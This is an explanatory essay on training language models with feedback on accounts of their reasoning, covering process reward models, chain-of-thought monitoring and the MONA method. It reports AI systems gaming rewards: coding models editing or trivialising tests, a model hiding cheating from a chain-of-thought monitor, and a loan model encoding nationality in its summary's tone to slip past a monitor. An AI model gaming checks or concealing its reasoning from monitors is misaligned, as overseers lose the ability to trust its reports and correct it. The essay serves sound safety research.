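# Whether human-readable summaries of model reasoning can serve as training feedback

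## What it means to train a model on an account of its reasoning

After a large language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to improve it. The model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends on the result, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. It can also depend on how the model reached the result, judged from a written description of its reasoning. Interest in scoring these descriptions comes mainly from tasks whose results nobody can check in time. The main weakness is that the description can differ from the reasoning, and rewarding good descriptions can widen the difference.

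### Training by reward

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and training makes use of that variation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against prepared tests, and added an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between set markers. The algorithm then rated each answer against its own group:

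advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 have the correct format. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each.

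A cruder method trains the model on its good outputs without also training it against its bad ones. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had a model write 96 solutions to each school maths problem. In one version of the training, they discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and trained the model to imitate the rest.

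Both methods use outcome feedback, a training signal that depends only on the result. Process feedback depends on how the model reached the result, as far as a judge can see it. The judge is the person or model that scores the reasoning from a description of it. The two signals can disagree, as they do on one of the problems that Uesato and colleagues used. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly multiplied three by two to get six masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. The answer is right, so outcome feedback gives the solution full marks, but a judge who reads the steps would reject the second step. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues,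 2026) describes the same weakness in current training, where rewarding only the final result can raise accuracy while the written reasoning becomes inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent.

### What the judge reads

A readable account is any text that a judge receives as a description of a model's reasoning. It may be the steps of a maths solution, a summary, or a report that the model writes afterwards. Much recent work uses the chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 Thinking produce one before each answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) recommends reading it because monitoring only actions and final outputs can be far less effective at catching misbehaviour.

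A model's chain of thought carries out some of its reasoning as well as describing it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain this by the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes each token, or piece of text, up through a fixed stack of layers, each of which computes an activation, a list of numbers for that token. Results from lower layers feed into higher ones, but a result from a high layer can return to a low one only if the model writes a token and then processes it with the rest of the text. A sufficiently long calculation in which each step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory.

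This gives the judge some evidence of how the model reasons on hard tasks, though less than it may seem, because shorter stretches of reasoning can stay in the activations. The text could also mean something other than its ordinary English sense, although Korbak and colleagues think that models trained on human writing mostly use words as people do. Uesato and colleagues similarly warned in 2022 that the written steps need not represent the model's computation, because most of it happens in the activations.

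Some newer designs use latent reasoning, which some researchers call neuralese. The model passes its intermediate reasoning on as activations instead of written words, so a judge has no text to read unless someone builds a decoder, a system trained to turn activations into text. The decoder's text is also an account of the reasoning, and it includes any mistakes the decoder makes.

### Why anyone would do without outcomes

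Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback for tasks that have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for other tasks. Mathematics problems with known answers have such a measure, but much valuable work does not.

Some outcomes arrive too late to serve as feedback. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote for Ought in 2022, gives the example of forecasting the long-term consequences of vaccines, which may take decades to check. A government that wants help with a policy also has to choose before it sees the effects. Other tasks have no single correct answer. *Tournament Style RL* lists stories, jokes and supportive advice among the things that are hard to train on because scores for them are noisy. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly distinguishes research that aims to improve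 a number or makes predictions an experiment can test from philosophy and futurism, which people can evaluate only by thinking about them.

Observing the outcome can also be dangerous. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how to tell whether a very capable AI system is safe. The direct test would be to put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead have to judge its safety from proxies, such as tests of honesty or measurements inside the network, and they can't safely correct that judgement by waiting for the real result.

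A model can also get a good outcome score in a way its developers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares it to lying about a birthday at a restaurant to get free cake. Coding agents have done it by making a program skip its tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that, on coding tasks with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Uesato and colleagues add that an assistant rewarded for users' reported satisfaction could gradually steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The steering would earn no reward if a judge scored each action by itself and later satisfaction did not count.

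The argument that process feedback protects against gaming is weaker than the others, because a model can also game the judge that scores its reasoning. Process feedback gives this protection only if the judge is harder to fool than the measure of success. An exact answer-checker for a maths problem is harder to fool than a network that has learned what good reasoning looks like. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, after observing that such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training.

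### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought, a non-profit machine learning lab, made the most general case for relying on process. It placed systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end against its final results. A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand and supervise directly.

An adviser on business decisions could be trained on outcomes, on process, or on a mix of the two. The outcome-based adviser is a network that learns from the returns on past trades, product launches and hires, so it comes to favour actions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine each proposal thoroughly. Ought places a third adviser between them, which imitates human decisions but uses a predictor of long-term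 returns to choose among several that look about equally good.

Ought argues that supervising a model's process makes AI both more useful and safer. People often trust a plan without having seen the result of anything similar. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because well-understood modules would unfold according to a well-understood plan. If developers can break a long task, such as a policy analysis, into short ones that make sense separately, people can demonstrate and correct the short ones today. Ought expects that without such a method, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations.

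The safety argument starts from the fact that nobody can write down an objective such as avoiding every side effect people would dislike if they understood it. Developers use a proxy instead, and a more capable system finds more ways to score well on it. If corrupting a sensor or an institution becomes the easiest way to get a high score, training on outcomes will eventually lead the system to do that. Ought thinks a system may avoid this failure if its builders understand what each component is meant to do and have good reasons to expect that it will.

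Keeping a system's reasoning interpretable can reduce its performance. Ought concedes that training end to end can almost always improve a system on any one metric, and that end-to-end systems had already displaced structured ones in computer vision and language processing. One reader of the essay doubted that companies would keep their components interpretable when end-to-end training performed better. Another questioned whether a hand-built system of thousands of lines is easier to predict than a network with a known objective, and suggested using scarce human attention to specify the outcome better. DeepSeek also favored leaving the reasoning unconstrained, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Ought wrote in 2022 that it was still undecided whether supervising reasoning or training on outcomes would prevail. Training on outcomes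 has since largely prevailed for tasks with checkable answers, as the recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero illustrates. Forecasting and policy, where Ought's argument was strongest, still lack the outcomes that such a recipe needs.

Applying the argument to a chain of thought requires the further premise that the written steps include what determined the answer. When a single network writes the chain, its steps may leave this out. Ought built its research assistant, Elicit, from separate language-model tasks such as search, summarisation and classification. In that kind of system, the text a supervisor approves is what the next component receives. Uesato and colleagues exempt only strictly modular systems from their warning about written reasoning. The word "process" also has different meanings in different proposals. Carlsmith, for example, uses "process-focused" for evaluating the system that produced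 a piece of work.

### How feedback on an account goes wrong

A judging error occurs when the judge wrongly scores an accurate account. For example, an account correctly states that the model treated five analyses of the same data as independent evidence, and the judge approves of that reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic mistakes of this sort on tasks without clear criteria. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light, without supporting evidence, even though no one was hiding anything from them. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) adds that labels for individual steps are hard to obtain without reference answers, and that higher scores for the steps may not lead to a better final result.

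In a translation error, the account does not match the reasoning it describes. A model might take its answer from a hint in the question and then write out a derivation that never mentions the hint. Researchers call an account faithful when it names the considerations that actually produced the result. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether chains of thought reflect the model's underlying behaviour in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. More expertise or time can reduce judging errors but may not help with a translation error, because the text may contain no sign of what is missing.

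Drift under training occurs when rewarding the account changes how well it matches the reasoning. For example, a model that used to write that it would edit the tests might still edit them after training but no longer write so. Korbak and colleagues explain why chains of thought are particularly at risk. When only the final answer earns reward, nothing pushes the reasoning text to look good, so an intention to cheat can appear there openly. Scoring the reasoning with a judge adds that pressure. They do not rule out such scoring, because supervising the reasoning might also make models reason more safely, and they call for research on the trade-off.

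### An illustration with invented numbers

Drift can arise even when the model is not trying to conceal anything. Suppose a coding model makes 100 attempts to repair a program. It repairs the fault in 50 and alters the tests as a shortcut in the other 50. All 100 pass the tests, so outcome feedback would reward every attempt and leave the shortcuts at 50%. A judge who sees only the accounts does better, because the account mentions the shortcut in 40 of the 50 cases and the judge rejects exactly those 40. Training then reproduces the mix of attempts among the 60 that were rewarded.

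| | First 100 attempts | Rewarded | Next 100 attempts (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 50 | 50 | 83 |
| Shortcut, and the account mentions it | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, and the account omits it | 10 | 10 | 17 |

Shortcuts fall from 50% of attempts to about 17%. The share of shortcuts that the judge can see falls from 80% to zero. Behaviour has improved while the judge has gone blind. If *s* is the share of attempts that take a shortcut and *v* the share of those shortcuts that the account reveals, then one round of training leaves a shortcut rate of

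*s*(1 − *v*) / (1 − *sv*)

which here is 0.1 / 0.6. A further round changes nothing, because the judge now rejects no one and rewards all 100 attempts. A developer who tracked only the rejection rate would see it drop from 40% to zero and might conclude that the shortcuts had gone.

The judge in this example makes no judging errors, since it scores every account correctly for what it contains. Ten translation errors were present at the start, and selection made them a larger share of what remained. Monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, has collapsed. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect with judging errors, where training on human approval would remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave those they are least likely to notice.

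Real training does not copy attempts in fixed proportions. A model might generalise from the 40 rejections and stop taking shortcuts, or it might learn to leave them out of its account more often. When OpenAI penalised a model for chains of thought that revealed cheating, the model cheated less than an unpenalised one, but the monitor could detect almost none of the remaining cheating.

Researchers who train a model on accounts of its reasoning need to check two things. The first is whether attempts whose accounts score well also produce good results. Researchers can check this only on tasks with verifiable results, even when they aim to train on tasks without them, so close agreement between scores and results on maths problems does not establish that the two would agree on forecasts. The second is whether the considerations in the account produced the result. The evidence for this is usually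 indirect, such as whether the answer changes when a researcher alters the chain of thought.

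## Marking each step of a maths solution

Process feedback is most likely to work in mathematics, because the model writes its solution in steps, a competent person can check each one, and the final answer provides an independent test of whether the marks were accurate. A process reward model, a network that scores individual steps, usually does the marking.

### How a process reward model works

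Developers train an ordinary language model on solutions that people or another program have marked step by step. The model reads a question and a solution up to the end of some step, then predicts that step's mark. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the actual mark. An outcome reward model has a similar design but is trained only on whether each solution reached the right final answer.

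To compare whole solutions, developers have to turn the step marks into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the probability that every step is correct:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p*ₜ is the estimated probability that step *t* is correct, given the question and the earlier steps. Suppose a shop takes 25% off an £80 jacket and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. Two solutions might score as follows, using invented probabilities.

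| | Solution A | *p* | Solution B | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25% of 80 is 20 | 0.98 | 25% off and 10% on makes 15% off | 0.20 |
| Step 2 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 0.95 | 15% of 80 is 12 | 0.95 |
| Step 3 | 60 plus 10% is 66 | 0.90 | 80 − 12 = 68 | 0.90 |
| Score | | 0.84 | | 0.17 |

Solution B scores badly because of its first step, even though the arithmetic that follows is sound. An average would have given it 0.68 and partly hidden the error. But multiplying the step probabilities also marks down long solutions. A worked example in Ought's *checking reasoning steps* multiplies 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 to get 0.18, although each step is more likely to be right than wrong. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, but the product worked better.

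Developers can use these scores to choose the best of many solutions a model has already written, or as a reward in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), for example, tried rewarding the model at the end of each step instead of once at the end of the answer. Only using the scores as a reward pushes the model towards writing whatever the judge scores highly.

### School problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They reported final-answer error, the share of problems the model got wrong, and reasoning error, the share of correct answers in which human raters found a mistake in the written steps.

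Some models learned by imitating human-written solutions, which counts as process feedback because they were trained to reproduce every step. Others were given five worked examples and then learned only from their own attempts that reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was either the most common one or one chosen using a reward model's scores.

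| How the model learned | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From written solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
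| From written solutions, then process scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of feedback made little difference to how often the final answer was wrong, but a large difference to how often a correct answer came from faulty steps. The reasoning error rates are rough estimates from 200 solutions per model. The 3.5% in the table would be 0.5% if a mistake counted only when both raters found it, and 6.5% if one rater was enough.

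Only the last row covers a model trained on the process model's scores. Its reasoning error was about the same as without that training, so there is no sign that the model learned to fool the judge. But the training was mild, with at most five rounds of imitating steps that the judge preferred. The human raters also checked only whether the steps were valid, so they would not have caught a translation error.

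### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their problems came from MATH, a set drawn largely from competitions. Human labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

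Lightman and colleagues then had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The solution with the highest process score was right on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model's choice and 69.6% for the most common answer. The process model also did better on 234 questions from recent exams, choosing a correct solution for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

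These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, and the process model's were selected for being unusually misleading. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model provided the labels instead of humans. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with either step labels or whole-solution labels, and step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to step labels showing where the error is. With whole-solution labels, the reward model has to infer which step failed, and on hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere. They think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because that study used only a few step labels, fewer than 10,000.

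OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented its result as a gain for safety too. It described a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning" and said that the method directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. It also reported a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method performed better. The experiment supports less than this, because only the reward model received step feedback and the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed. The study showed that step labels produce a reward model that is better at judging finished solutions, but it did not test what happens to a model's reasoning when it is trained with that reward model. OpenAI said it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

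### How outcomes get into the step labels

Known answers helped produce the step labels in both studies. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the correct final answer because it sometimes helped them resolve their own misunderstandings. After an initial phase, the researchers mainly chose solutions for labelling that their current process model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Such a solution almost certainly contained a mistake the model had missed. Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a full reference solution. They had too few step labels to train a process model from scratch, so they started with a copy of an outcome model.

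Later work relies more heavily on outcomes, since expert labels are slow and expensive. The most common automatic method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) traces to a system called Math-Shepherd, takes a solution up to a given step and has a model finish it many times. The step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) instead had Gemini 3 Pro label the steps, and also showed it the correct final answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) is an exception because it takes its labels from the proof-checking program Lean.

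A label based on continuations measures whether the model can still reach the answer, which can differ from whether the step is true. The solution about Tyrion's masks said that "there are 2 days in a day". Someone continuing from that line could easily multiply six by two and get the right answer, so the false step could earn a high label. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) makes the same assumption in a formal definition. Under that definition, a solution with any incorrect step must end in a wrong answer, so the Tyrion solution contains no incorrect step.

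*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and one on PRM800K's human labels. It uses ProcessBench, a test in which a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. On school problems the two versions have similar F1 scores, 62.5 and 68.2 out of 100, but on the olympiad-level problems of OmniMath they score 7.7 and 44.3. One likely reason is that a model rarely finishes a very hard problem from any point, so Math-Shepherd gives even sound steps low labels. The two sets of labels also cover different solutions, which may explain part of the gap.

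Step marks have therefore worked best where researchers could calibrate them against outcomes. In mathematics, known answers helped researchers choose what to label, helped labellers mark it, and let researchers confirm that the marks picked out better solutions. A developer who wants to mark the steps of a twenty-year forecast has no known answer to use in these ways.

### Step scores as a reward

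DeepSeek tried step rewards in *DeepSeekMath*, but a year later it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by checking answers instead because it was concerned about reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, so using one brings back the weakness that answer checking had removed.

Checking only the final answer can miss flawed reasoning, the problem process feedback was meant to solve. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Claude judge the reasoning in 2,000 samples from a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Of the solutions with correct answers, 26.28% contained flawed reasoning. One proposed finding a counterfeit coin by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which would not balance even if all were genuine, but still gave the correct number of weighings.

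Ye and colleagues use the step scores to filter solutions rather than adding them to the answer reward. They argue that adding them would invite reward hacking, because the process model learned from an earlier collection of solutions and is unreliable on the new kinds that training keeps producing. The model being trained writes more attempts than training will use, the answer-checker separates right from wrong, and the process model ranks the right ones by their average step score. Training keeps the highest-ranked of these and a similar number of wrong attempts, and the reward still depends only on the answer.

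They report that the filter improves both accuracy and reasoning quality, with an advantage of almost 2% over their baselines for the same amount of compute. The filter is modest at detecting bad reasoning. Discarding the lower-ranked half of the correct solutions removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. Filtering also still puts pressure on the written steps, because the model learns from the attempts that the judge prefers. In the invented example of the coding model, that was enough to hide every remaining shortcut.

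Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the signals directly by training a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K. For the step reward, a program compared each intermediate result with those in the reference solution, so no learned judge was needed. The reward was the share that matched, with a penalty for writing far too many steps.

| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
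|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 0.56 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 0.40 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 0.60 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | not given |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | not given |

Rewarding steps alone gave the most right answers. The paper's abstract says it also gave more valid steps, but the results show the reverse: about 10 of 45 solutions had valid reasoning, compared with 18 under the answer reward. With the step reward, the model wrote long chains of individually plausible calculations that repeated or contradicted one another, because the reward counted matching steps and didn't measure whether they fitted together. When a small share of the reward was for right answers, 27 of 45 solutions had valid reasoning, though slightly fewer answers were right. These differences could be partly chance, since the test used one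 small model and 45 problems. They suggest that a reward for good steps can raise accuracy while making the written account worse, even when a program checks the steps exactly.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes

A reward model trained only on outcomes can also learn to judge individual steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a model only to predict whether final answers were right, and found that its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a bad step was easier for the network than working out the answer, and warned that the result might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

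Fan and colleagues turned the observation into a training method called TIPS. A judge model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, marks every step, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training rewards the judge only for a correct verdict, not for its step marks. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, and o1-mini scored 87.9.

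The explanation depends on how closely the steps determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues express it as a lower bound on the information that the judge's written reasoning carries about which steps are correct:

information about steps ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*(error) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

*D* is whether the solution is right, *R* is the judge's internal representation before it starts to write, and *Y* is the set of true step labels. Each *H* measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about *D* before the judge reasons, the second grows with the judge's error rate, up to one half, and the third is the uncertainty about *D* that would remain once the step labels were known. If the first term is 0.9 bits and the judge errs 10% of the time, the second is about 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine *D*, the third term is zero and the reasoning must carry at least 0.43 bits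 about them. If the third term is instead 0.5 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning carries any information about the steps.

Even in the good case, the guarantee is small. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, while finding the first error among ten steps can take more than three bits. Written reasoning that contained only the correct verdict would satisfy the bound. The evidence that TIPS teaches a model to locate errors therefore comes from the experiments, which also show where it stops working. On tasks where an agent uses tools, the average gain in finding the first error was 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Agents often fail because they omit an action or gather too little evidence, and then there may be no wrong step to find. One older Qwen model kept getting better at verdicts while its step marks improved briefly and then got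 worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut to the verdict.

Better step marks also did little to improve the choice of answers. When the judge picked the best of eight solutions, TIPS raised average accuracy from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Outcome training had the opposite effect on judges of more open-ended work. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two responses to a request, give reasons and pick the better one. The "outcome" here is which response an expert annotator preferred. In one case the request was for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The annotator preferred the second response, partly because the first broke the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but for its emoji, its clear layout and a heading stating that the limit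 was met, and it did not check the length.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 break each annotator's explanation into separate points and kept the examples with three to seven points. The judge under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five. Another model pairs these reasons with the human points and scores each pair from 0 to 1, using each reason at most once so that one vague remark cannot match several points. Rationale consistency is the total score divided by the number of human points, averaged over all examples. In the game example, o3-mini scored 0 out of 4 and the larger o3 scored 3 out of 4.

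The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. A judge may have a good reason that the annotator didn't list, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of correct verdicts had bad reasons. The measure does distinguish between models with similar verdicts. Across the test, o3-mini picked the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The measure doesn't show whether the listed reasons produced the verdict, because a judge could choose a response by its length and then list the points a human would raise.

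The researchers then trained judges in two ways, rewarding some for correct verdicts alone and others for the verdict score multiplied by a score for the reasons. The two groups had nearly the same verdict accuracy during training. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict reward and fell to almost zero under the combined one. On two other benchmarks, the larger of the two judges averaged 84.6% with the combined reward and 80.3% without it. The improvement in reasons carried over only weakly to creative writing, where consistency rose from 0.24 to 0.25.

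The condition that Fan and colleagues identified would explain why outcome training improved the checking of maths steps but degraded these reasons. The validity of a derivation largely determines whether its answer is right, so a judge does better by checking it. People's preferences between two advertisements correlate with length, layout and tone, and a judge can do well by learning those correlations. Developers most need to judge the reasoning on tasks where they cannot check the result, and those tasks tend to resemble comparing advertisements more than checking a derivation.

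Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge learned to list reasons that matched the human ones, but then gave verdicts that did not follow from them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the verdict score prevented this, because good reasons received no reward unless the verdict was also right. This requires a trusted verdict for every training example.

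## Approving a proposed action before its results are known

A judge can also score an action before anyone carries it out. If a model proposes to email a supplier, the judge decides whether sending the email looks useful, and the model's reward for that step depends on this judgement rather than the supplier's reply. The method doesn't need a known answer, unlike most methods of scoring individual steps in mathematics. It also stops training from rewarding a harmful action because it happened to produce a good result. However, the judge has to predict what the action would lead to.

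### The training rule

In work at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through two or more actions that would not have earned it separately. For example, a model might write weak tests for a program and then write a program that passes only weak tests.

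Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. At step *t*, it looks for the action that maximises the expected value of

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

where *r*ₜ is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. MONA instead maximises

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

where *A*ₜ is the judge's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The judge looks ahead, but the training algorithm does not. In practice, training works as follows:

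1. The model attempts the whole task, which may take many steps.
2. The judge scores each action from the situation and the action alone, ignoring what happened next.
3. A program cuts the attempt into single steps and treats each one as a complete task with its own reward.
4. The usual algorithm makes the high-scoring actions more likely.

Suppose a model writes tests and then code, and the judge checks only whether the tests are correct. With invented scores, and γ set to 1, the two methods would credit the tests like this:

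| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards trivial tests because they make the code easier to write. MONA removes that push by giving trivial and varied tests the same credit. It would push the model towards varied tests only if the judge also valued coverage.

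Farquhar and colleagues show formally that a model trained with MONA gains nothing at one step by influencing later states and rewards. It can still gain by misleading the judge about the current step. MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits inside one step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected output.

### What the models learned

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments they had designed to allow multi-step hacking. In the two that used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same scores at every step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

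In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a solution. A fixed copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness. The solution's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed, with a penalty for long code. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement through training.

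After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was cheating openly. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. It earned less training reward than the ordinary model but scored higher on separate tests that the researchers had kept back.

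In the loan environment, the model first summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

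MONA reached roughly that ceiling. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English, then use that tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, reward fell sharply for the ordinary model but barely changed for the MONA model.

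This is a translation error, and it occurred even though the next step received only the text that the monitor had checked, as in Ought's modular systems. The summary conveyed a consideration that it never named. The model did this even without the monitor's penalty. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

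The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The intended behaviour is to push in one box, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. In the main experiment, an exact algorithm, with no neural network, computed the best moves for different planning horizons. The agent pushed in one box when it looked one step ahead and used approval. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera.

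Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the grid. Using the team's released data, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated that ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. This confirms the published contrast but is not an independent replication, because Heath did not repeat the full training runs. Farquhar and colleagues also started from a network that always hacked, and MONA trained the hacking out of it. That suggests MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only preventing the model from discovering the hack.

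These environments are simple, and the researchers built them to contain a hack. They also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, but ordinary training never settled on the collusion they had expected, so they could not test whether MONA prevents it. The results do show that scoring every step is not enough to prevent hacking. In both language environments, the ordinary model received a score for its first step, as in process supervision, and still learned a first step that passed inspection and set up a hack in the second.

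### Two meanings of "process-based"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed essentially the same idea, process-based supervision, which he credited mainly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In an analysis of Karnofsky's version, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of an AI designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, such as listing the existing designs and the cost of their parts, and then thinks again. Auditors score a random sample of these proposals before anyone acts on them. The scores are used to adjust only the thinking since the previous step, and the AI has no live internet access or contact with people while it thinks.

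Byrnes at first assumed that the plan depended on keeping the unseen thinking short, but later understood that it did not. The AI could think for five hours in a form nobody can read and then propose sending an email, and Karnofsky would still call the supervision process-based. The auditors see a series of steps that looks like a process, but each step is the product of thinking they haven't seen.

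The term therefore covers two safeguards. Ought uses it to mean that people supervise the reasoning steps themselves, while Karnofsky uses it to mean that no reward from real consequences reaches the model. Karnofsky's auditors judge what the AI proposes to do and any reasons it offers, but nothing in the method checks whether those reasons produced the proposal. MONA has the same gap, since its judge scores an action and may never see how the model chose it.

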